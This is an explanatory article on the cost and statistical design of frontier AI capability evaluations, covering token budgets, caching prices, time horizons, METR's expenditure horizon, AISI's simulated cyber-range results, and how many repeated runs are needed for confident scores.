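Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions of gotree failed one test out of 2,001, so strictly they don't count as complete. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes $100 to $400 for rebuilding it in several programming languages with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

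The price of a billion tokens depends mainly on caching. The 200-step run on Claude Fable 5.2 cost about 39 cents per million tokens, so a billion tokens at that rate would cost about $390. At $1.20 per million, the upper bound from AISI's March study, a billion tokens would cost $1,200.

The gotree run is also a check on the claim that weeks of work take billions of tokens. It probably used less than half a billion for at least two weeks of human work. Even if every token came from the cache, $251 would buy at most about 500 million at 50 cents per million. That price is an assumption for cached input on Opus 4.7, based on a tenth of the price of fresh input on Opus 4.8. The run may have been unusually cheap, because the program is open source and the model may have seen its code in training. Epoch AI found signs that memorisation did not explain most of the results but couldn't rule it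 out.

For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI uses the 15 medium and large programs, asks for each in two programming languages, and runs every task three times, for a total of 90 runs per model. Each run can use up to 10 billion tokens and last up to seven days. A model's entry would cost about $22,600 if every run cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 if every run cost $2,600.

Much of that money goes to failed attempts. Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in the original test, at 56%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 44%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the largest programs.

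### Why each further gain costs more

When an evaluator keeps the same tasks and raises the budget, the score rises more and more slowly. AISI found in March that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 percentage points. The table overstates the cost because it assumes that every run uses its whole budget, while successful runs stop early.

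| Token budget per run | Success rate | Average tokens per success | Tokens per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million | – |
| 4 million | 10% | 39 million | 37 million |
| 8 million | 16% | 51 million | 74 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 76 million | 149 million |
| 32 million | 27% | 121 million | 297 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million | 520 million |

Steady progress in the success rate requires exponential growth in spending. Doubling the budget from 2 to 4 million tokens per run raises the success rate by 5.4 points. Doubling it from 16 to 32 million produces the same gain but adds 16 million tokens per run instead of 2 million. Ten further doublings would multiply the budget by 1,024.

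The pattern makes sense if each task has its own budget threshold. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little on a logarithmic scale. The agent's chance of success is therefore low below a certain budget and climbs steeply around it. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks that take one to two hours, two to four hours, and four to eight hours. Each doubling of the budget then makes about the same number of additional tasks feasible, so the overall score rises in a nearly straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

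In a real test, later steps also cost more because the agent re-reads a longer record and pays for each token. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) has 77 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Across all models, the first hour took 18% of the spending and produced 58% of the solved tasks. The second hour took 31% and the third 51%, and each produced 21% of the solutions. A solution in the third hour therefore cost nearly eight times as much as one in the first.

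Those spending shares are close to what the square law predicts. If the cost per minute rose steadily from zero, the first, second and third hours would account for 11%, 33% and 56% of the three-hour total.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long tasks on a computer desktop, suggests a similar pattern outside programming and cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks using 37,000 tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% using 150,000, and Opus 4.8 completed 20.5% using 225,000. Each of the first 14 percentage points took under 3,000 tokens per task, and each later point took about 30,000. But this compares three different models, so it doesn't show how much any one of them would gain from a larger budget.

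People seem to keep benefiting from extra time for longer than agents do. METR (2026) depicts human results as levelling off more slowly than agents' results as spending increases. METR considers this accurate for most tasks today but expects it could change.

### What a cap hides

A fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks, so it affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. AISI estimated horizons for an 80% chance of success on its cybersecurity suite. For the most capable models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

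The larger budget also raised the estimated speed of progress, making the trend in horizons about 60% steeper among models from the past year. An evaluator with a low cap could therefore underestimate both what current models can do and how fast models are improving.

The 14-hour figure is only precise enough to show that the horizon is well beyond 2 hours. When AISI described the suite in spring 2026, the longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is outside the range of its data. AISI also said that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

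The gain is also smaller than the power law might suggest. Under the law, 20 times the tokens would be enough for tasks 20 to 72 times longer, but in AISI's figures the horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. The two measures differ because the law describes the recorded success that used the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires success four times out of five. The horizon is the safer guide for planning a budget, and by that measure token use grew faster than task length.

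AISI keeps the low cap for tracking trends because the cap makes models from different years comparable and leaves some tasks unsolved. On its simulated networks, AISI wants to find out how far an agent can get, so it allows up to 100 million tokens. It thinks performance would probably still improve with more.

Readers often can't tell which kind of test produced a published score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind part of AISI's later study, reviews 61 sources that report results on the tests it uses. It found no token budget in 69% of them and no cost limit in 93%.

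### Where more tokens did not help

Larger budgets don't always raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public tests with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the software indicated whether an answer was right. With 398 tasks in total, the design comes to nearly 24,000 runs.

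The researchers then compared scores at these budgets with scores at the largest budget others typically use. The budget increases differ widely in size, so the last column converts each score gain to points per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Typical budget | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
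| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond typical levels would do little to improve scores on both programming tests. For TerminalBench, that conclusion depends on a budget increase of only 37%, and the score was still rising quickly for an increase of that size. Most of the improvement came before the 7.3 million tokens that count as typical here, which helps explain why AISI could report a gain of about 25% on the two tests when it raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

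The FrontierMath result is fragile because the sample had only 12 problems. The 11.7-point gain equals between one and two problems, and it varied greatly between models.

On HealthBench, a token budget 625 times larger made almost no difference, and all six models had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. The test asks a model to respond to a medical conversation, and a second model grades the response against criteria written by doctors. The agent can't run anything to test its answer. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can in programming, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this view, with a gain of 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't.

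McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat HealthBench curve may be due to their scaffold or the grading model. They used a single simple scaffold, and a better one might use extra tokens to achieve a higher score.

### How to choose a token budget

Irregular proposed using cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts, as a guide. When the budget is very small, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost per success at first, but beyond some point it rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to agents that have made a fatal mistake or face a problem they can't solve. AISI suggests looking for the bottom of this U-shaped curve to avoid overspending.

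For a risk assessment, the bottom of the curve is usually too early to stop. If success rises with the logarithm of the budget and most runs use their full allowance, cost per success is

> price per token × *B* / (*c* × ln(*B* / *B*₀))

where *B* is the budget, *B*₀ is the budget at which the first successes appear, and *c* measures how fast success rises. This expression is lowest when *B* is about 2.7 times *B*₀. In the example with 5% success at 2 million tokens, the cheapest budget is about 3 million, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. The same model reaches 30% at 50 million.

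The hourly figures from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* show the same conflict. Stopping every run after one hour would have saved 82% of the money and cut the cost per success by more than two thirds, but it would have missed 42% of the solutions. A company that only wants cheap work might accept that, but an evaluator testing whether a model can do something dangerous should not, because the missing solutions may include the most important ones. Cost per success is still useful for estimating how much an attacker or a customer would have to spend to get a result. Over the full test, it ranged from $19 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $838 with GPT-6 Astra.

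AISI is working on what it calls a minimum informative budget, the smallest budget at which giving a model more tokens no longer brings new tasks within its reach. Finding it doesn't require separate tests at every budget. The software records how many tokens each agent had used when it succeeded, so one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller limit. McFadyen and colleagues check whether the curve has levelled off by looking at the last doubling:

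> growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

A curve counts as flat if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million. For those models, the minimum informative budget is higher than the largest one tried.

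Under this rule, two late successes are enough to make a curve count as rising on a test with 100 tasks and five runs of each, and one is enough on the 12 FrontierMath problems. With samples this small, an evaluator could keep doubling the budget because of a lucky run, or stop too soon because no run happened to succeed late.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to spend the budget on one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs that shared it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, it raised the average from 66% to 72%, but only once the total budget passed 5 to 10 million tokens. Below that, each run was too short to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath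 three of them did better with one long run.

*Infrathon* (2026), which tests whether agents can speed up the software that AI systems run on, found a similar split between small and large jobs. One long run beat two or four shorter runs with the same total GPU time in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. But for the smallest components, the best of four short runs slightly outperformed the long one.

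A token budget that is large enough for one model may be too small for its successor. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time. Evaluators therefore have to recheck their budgets for each new generation of models.

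## Do more capable models cost more to test?

Matching an older model's score usually gets cheaper with newer models, but finding the limit of a new model's ability tends to get more expensive, because the limit lies at longer tasks. Analysts disagree about how the cost of a model's work is changing relative to a person's wages for the same work. People often confuse these three measures, although METR separates them in a note on how to describe what agents can do.

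OpenAI's releases in September 2026 moved the first two costs in opposite directions. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored better than their GPT-5.6 predecessors at half the price or less. A pass through OSWorld-Pro cost about $2,900 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and would cost at most half that with GPT-6 Sol if it used the same number of tokens. But an evaluator who wanted to know the most that OpenAI's models could do had to test the new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists its price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the $4 and $20 that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 Sol.

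Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found the same split in *The Price of Progress* (2026), which studies the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests. METR quotes their conclusion that a fixed level of performance becomes "dramatically cheaper over time" while frontier performance requires more spending. The cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, presumably because evaluators keep running them on the newest models.

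New models can solve tasks that their predecessors could hardly have solved at any price, as well as do the same work with fewer tokens. The cost of reaching a fixed score therefore measures only part of their progress. METR cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that the gains between generations came mainly from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than from greater efficiency.

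The cost of getting the same result doesn't always fall with a new release. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about as much per success as GPT-5.5, or slightly more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that successful runs with GPT-6 Astra cost substantially less than with GPT-5.6 Sol when both models' tokens were priced equally. At list prices, Astra is cheaper only if it needs fewer than 40% as many tokens as Sol.

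### Two readings of METR's cost data

The disagreement about wages began with a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how a model's time horizon grows as METR allows more money per task. The line for humans is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten.

An analysis from December 2025 calculated hourly costs from these curves by dividing the budget at each point by the time horizon reached there. At the cheapest point on each curve, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for the human engineers. The rate climbed steeply closer to a model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours. Its total cost per task therefore rose from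 about $10 to $240, or about 25 times as much for a horizon less than three times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which the analyst took as moderate evidence that these costs were rising exponentially at the frontier.

A later analysis used METR's records of individual runs instead. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks about as long as the model's 50% horizon and divided the token cost by the cost of paying a person to do the same work. For current frontier models, the typical ratio was about 3%, or $3.60 per hour of human work at $120 an hour, and it showed no upward trend across successive models. Limiting the spending per task to 1/4 or even 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in horizons, which still doubled roughly every three months.

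Much of the gap between the two results comes from how METR estimates a horizon. It fits a curve to successes and failures on tasks of every length, so a success on a six-hour task can raise a two-hour horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its estimated horizon did not reach that range until the budget exceeded $10 per task. Above $10, most of the horizon's growth came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Dividing the budget for those long tasks by the much shorter horizon inflates the hourly rate. According to the later analysis, it was inflated by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

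The curve-based estimate has other problems, some of which its author pointed out. It covers few models, and two of them, o3 and GPT-5, account for much of the upward trend. METR had approximated their costs with the prices of o1, an especially expensive model. The author also had to choose when a curve counts as flat, and used the point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

The 3% figure is biased in the other direction because it counts only successes, and agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failures raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they failed, but changed it little for most other models. The costs are also approximate. METR's data gave only a total token count for most runs, so the analysis charged every token at the average of the input and output prices. This may overstate the cost of agents,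 since nearly all their tokens are input, although the estimates were reasonably close for a few runs with known costs. Scaffolds also differed between models.

The run records are better evidence of how costs change from one model to the next than a handful of points on a chart. But they don't refute the steep rise in cost along a single model's curve, and an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability has to pay those higher costs.

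### From a user's cost to an evaluator's bill

A company can get close to the 3% figure by giving agents only the tasks they are likely to finish. An evaluator also needs failures, because a test that the model passes completely can't show the limit of its ability. At the 50% horizon, half the runs fail by definition, so if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success costs 6% of the human cost. The evaluator also has to pay for runs on tasks well beyond the horizon, where nearly all of them fail.

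The curve-based figures are useful for setting a spending limit on each run, but the total is better estimated from the average cost of real runs. METR had to allow each run up to about $240 for GPT-5 to show a two-hour horizon, but the average run could have cost far less. In AISI's March study, for example, the average run cost far less than the most expensive one.

Even the optimistic reading implies that testing costs will rise. If the ratio stays at 3% and horizons double every three months, a two-hour horizon becomes 32 hours after a year. A successful run on a task at the horizon then costs about $115 instead of $7.20, or 16 times as much, although the model's cost relative to a person's hasn't changed. The 3% ratio already accounts for price cuts because it uses each model's own prices. Under the pessimistic reading, costs would rise even faster.

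The cost of running a whole suite grows more slowly, because most of its tasks are shorter than the horizon. A model that gets better at those tasks may finish them in fewer steps. The main expense is adding tasks near the new horizon, which evaluators have to keep doing as models outgrow the old ones.

### The same network, three models

AISI's tests on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, show what happens to the bill when the task stays the same and the model changes. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, lists the costs:

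| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest token prices of the three models, but its cost per success is undefined because it never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions AISI's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Ruling that out would take more runs, with no obvious stopping point. A weak model can therefore cost more to test thoroughly than a strong one, whose runs end when it succeeds.

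Between the two Astra models, the median cost fell by 61%. OpenAI's price cut explains part of this, but how much depends on caching. The prices of fresh input, cache storage and output all fell by 20%. The price of cached input fell by 60%, from $1 to 40 cents per million tokens. If *r* is the share of GPT-6 Astra's bill that went on cached input, then

> cost of the same tokens at the new prices = $429 × (0.8 − 0.4 × *r*)

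Any difference between that figure and $168 must come from using fewer tokens or from caching more of them:

| Share of the old bill spent on cached input | Same tokens at the new prices | Further reduction needed to reach $168 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $343 | 51% |
| 50% | $257 | 35% |
| 68% | $227 | 26% |
| 80% | $206 | 18% |
| 100% | $172 | 2% |

The 68% row matches the 100-step run in the first section, priced at GPT-6 Astra's rates. If AISI's runs were similar, the new prices saved about $202 of the $261, and the model's efficiency or better caching saved the other $59. Someone who knew only about the 20% cut would attribute far too much of the saving to the model.

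Better caching could explain the $59 saving without any reduction in tokens. With a record of 200,000 tokens, each cache expiry adds $1.92 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, so avoiding about 31 expiries would save the full amount. But GPT-6.2 Astra probably did use fewer tokens. Its median run took 64% less time, which faster serving could partly explain, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

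All of this assumes that AISI calculated each model's cost from that model's list prices, with the discount for cached text. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, several days before OpenAI released the model. If AISI used GPT-6 Astra's rates for both, the whole 61% comes from fewer tokens or better caching, not price cuts. Token counts for each run, split by type, would settle the question.

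Long prompts complicate the comparison further. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI doubles the price of input and cached text, and raises the price of output by half, for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. The 200-step run from the first section exceeds that threshold in its last 68 steps, so it would cost about $36 on GPT-6.2 Astra instead of $24.64 at standard rates. A scaffold that condenses the record before it reaches 272,000 tokens avoids the surcharge.

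The successful runs cost roughly $2,000 in total for GPT-6.2 Astra and $4,700 for GPT-6 Astra, if the medians are close to the averages. These sums are small compared with the cost of the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the network. The widely reported $50 was the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and that model's median run cost more than three times as much. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a corrected test may cost more to solve.

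Comparing the models with human labour would require the time that skilled people take to do the same task, which these numbers don't include. Some news coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months of construction, but Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building it.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

METR (2026) has proposed comparing agents with people by an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it and human workers make the same progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets but less on larger ones, because it runs out of useful ideas sooner. The measure suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster, because the score records how much progress the agent made in each run, not only whether it passed.

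The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. In two years, contributors reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

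Six models then worked as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. A run could last five days and cost up to $10,000, including tokens and chips. The agents had access to 32 H100s, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of that money, though it doubts that a more efficient one would change the horizons much.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, which means that $3,300 spent on either it or human contributors would make the training about 1.3% faster. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300.

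These values depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Making human work ten times as expensive lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The two models switch order in the first row, where they are nearly equal. METR argues that the comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar values, which seems right for large differences but not for small ones. METR also left the contributors' chip costs out of the human estimate while including the agents'. That matters little here, since the two people it interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records.

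An evaluator's budget therefore has to exceed the model's horizon. A run that stops at $1,000 can't locate a crossing at $3,300. Under the highest assumption about human costs, Opus 4.8's horizon is $14,400, which is more than the $10,000 that METR allowed for a run, so that figure depends on what the agent would have done with more money. If better models have longer horizons, each generation needs a larger budget. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all newer than the models it tested. Anthropic says Opus 5 matches earlier performance with 26% fewer steps on average, which would make each improvement cheaper and could lengthen the horizon.

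Splitting the money between several short runs would not give the same answer as one long run. METR suspects agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run would mostly find the same ones. One long run shows where progress slows, but METR warns that the intermediate scores can mislead if the agent plans around its remaining budget. An agent with a week to work may spend the first day on preparation that produces no score, while one with only a day would start with quick improvements. METR therefore recommends telling both agents and people their budget and how they will be scored.

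Checking the results adds to the cost. Training times vary by chance, and the best score in a long series of attempts is often a lucky one. METR did at least 40 re-runs of every solution that appeared to make progress, and of the three best intermediate solutions for every $500 spent. Forty runs of about 86 seconds on eight H100s take 7.6 H100-hours, or $19 at $2.50 per H100-hour. A $10,000 run has up to 60 intermediate solutions to check, which costs up to about $1,100. Without these checks, METR would have credited GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 with progress they hadn't made.

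The expenditure horizon is undefined once an agent beats people at every budget, because their curves of score against spending never cross. An evaluator could instead use a fixed score and report the ratio of the human cost of reaching it to the agent's cost. That ratio remains meaningful however good the agent becomes, and the evaluator doesn't have to keep spending to find a crossing.

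## How many repeated runs does a confident answer need?

The number of runs multiplies nearly every cost in the previous sections, and how many an evaluator needs depends on the question. For an average score over a whole suite, the first few runs of each task bring most of the benefit of repeating. But to show that a model almost never succeeds at one dangerous task, an evaluator may have to run that task hundreds of times.

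### Why identical runs differ

A model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, but identical runs can still differ because computers round numbers as they add them. The rounding errors depend on the order of the additions, which changes with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the software picks.

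One different token can change the rest of an agent's run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, ten times each. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one agent looked for a particular piece of code in a single file, while the other checked the source code by searching a whole directory. The first agent put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

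The experiment took 60,000 runs and produced ten scores for each of 12 setups. The highest and lowest of the ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread. If a developer reports a 3-point improvement from one pass with each model, the difference may be due to chance.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose a suite has *N* tasks and the agent attempts each one *K* times. Each task has its own success rate *p*, the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run. A single attempt scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *K* independent attempts divides that variance by *K*.

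The agent's result on a randomly chosen task therefore varies for two reasons. Some tasks are easier than others, and the variance of *p* from task to task measures this (the between-task variance). The agent may also be lucky or unlucky in its *K* attempts. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks is the within-task variance, and dividing it by *K* gives the part that comes from luck. The two parts add up, and averaging over *N* tasks divides the sum by *N*:

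> variance of the average score = between-task variance / *N* + within-task variance / (*N* × *K*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Miller (2024) split the variance this way for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses the same form. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second, so Miller recommends adding questions as the simplest way to make a score more precise.

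### These tasks, or tasks like them?

The formula treats the suite as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, which is right for an evaluator who wants to know how well the model would do on such work in general. An evaluator who only wants to know how well it does on these particular tasks can drop the first term, which accounts for the choice of tasks. The variance is then the within-task variance divided by *N* × *K*.

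The US standards agency, NIST, calls the two quantities generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which announced a statistical guide in February 2026, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A risk assessment usually needs the generalized figure, because people who misuse a model won't limit themselves to the evaluator's tasks.

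A breakdown that METR published for GPT-5 shows how much the choice matters. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, so that its average is 50%. The tasks it always passes or always fails each lie 0.5 from that average, which makes the between-task variance ⅔ × 0.5² = 0.167. Only the mixed tasks add within-task variance, which is ⅓ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.083. The standard errors are then:

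| Design | Total runs | Standard error for tasks like these | Standard error for exactly these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one run each | 30 | 9.1 points | 5.3 points |
| 30 tasks, six runs each | 180 | 7.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 30 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 7.5 points | 0 |
| 180 tasks, one run each | 180 | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

Running each task six times costs six times as much as running it once, but shrinks the standard error by only 15% when the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks. Spending the same money on six times as many tasks shrinks it by 59%. Even unlimited runs of the original tasks would shrink it by only 18%. If the goal is to measure performance on only the tasks tested, extra runs and extra tasks reduce the standard error equally.

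The example probably understates the value of repeats a little. METR runs each task about six to eight times, and a model that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a better-than-even chance of passing six runs out of six. If the "always" and "never" tasks really had success rates of 95% and 5%, six runs would shrink the standard error by 21%.

### How much repeats help on real tests

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% for the model that gained most.

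They also show that treating five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about similar problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about only these 99. With correct intervals for similar problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

In *L2-Bench* (2026), a 1,000-task test of language-teaching skills, differences between tasks account for an even larger share of the variance, 85 to 92%, so three runs per task are plenty.

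Both tests require a single answer per question, and agents seem to be noisier. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same 500 tasks in every pass, so the spread of their scores comes entirely from within-task variance. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, averaged 34.4% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. This implies a within-task variance of 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, about half the total, so unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by at most 29%. For Devstral-2, a stronger model in another scaffold, the maximum reduction is 14%. These estimates are rough because ten passes don't give a precise standard deviation. Bjarnason and colleagues expect the noise to grow as tasks get longer, but they haven't tested that.

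More tasks would usually be the better purchase if they cost nothing to make. Someone has to write and check each new task, though, and Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

> best number of runs per task = √(within-task variance / between-task variance × cost of a new task / cost of a run)

In the GPT-5 example the variance ratio is 0.5, so six runs per task are best when a new task costs 72 times as much as a run. If each run costs $10, a new task would cost $720, which seems low for one that takes a skilled person two hours to attempt. An evaluator who spreads the cost of a task over ten models should count only a tenth of it for each, which favours fewer repeats. Once the suite exists and every task has had one run, any further spending on it can only go to repeats. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs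 per task in any case, because an evaluator can't separate the two variances with only one.

### How many failures prove that a model can't do something?

Averages are little use when the question is whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

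> highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The table prices each run at $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network.

| Failures in a row | True success rate could still be | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $168 |
| 3 | 63% | $504 |
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
| 59 | 5% | $9,912 |
| 299 | 1% | $50,232 |

For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. The actual cost would probably be higher, because $168 is the price of a successful run and an agent that fails may keep going until its budget runs out. At the median time of 15.4 hours, 299 runs would take more than six months if run one after another, so the evaluator would need many copies of the network.

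A single verified success proves that the model can do the task. Measuring how reliably it can do so takes more runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its true success rate at 78% or more by the same arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which puts its rate at 76% or more, so these results can't show which model is more reliable.

Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. With 100 attempts at 1% each, the chance of at least one success is 63%. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of success needs about 58 failed runs for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker who can make ten attempts, that means about 584 runs, or $98,000. A short series of failures is therefore weak evidence of safety against a persistent attacker, and few evaluators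 could do the full number of runs for more than one or two tasks.

The bound also applies only to the setup tested. Three hundred failures with a budget of 10 million tokens are weak evidence of what the same model would do with 50 million.

### Telling two models apart

To compare two models, the evaluator has to choose the smallest difference worth finding and an acceptable chance of missing it. The chance of detecting a real difference of that size is the test's power, and the usual target is 80%. If repeated passes vary with a standard deviation *s* and the true difference is *d*, then

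> passes needed per model ≈ 15.7 × (*s* / *d*)²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of passes for their typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. The costs in the last column are based on $1.84 per run, the average in the Princeton project.

| True difference | Passes per model | Runs for two models on 500 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 1,000 | $1,840 |
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 | $3,680 |
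| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 | $16,560 |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 | $66,240 |

Halving the difference quadruples the cost. The figures apply only to these 500 tasks, and a claim about similar tasks is harder to support.

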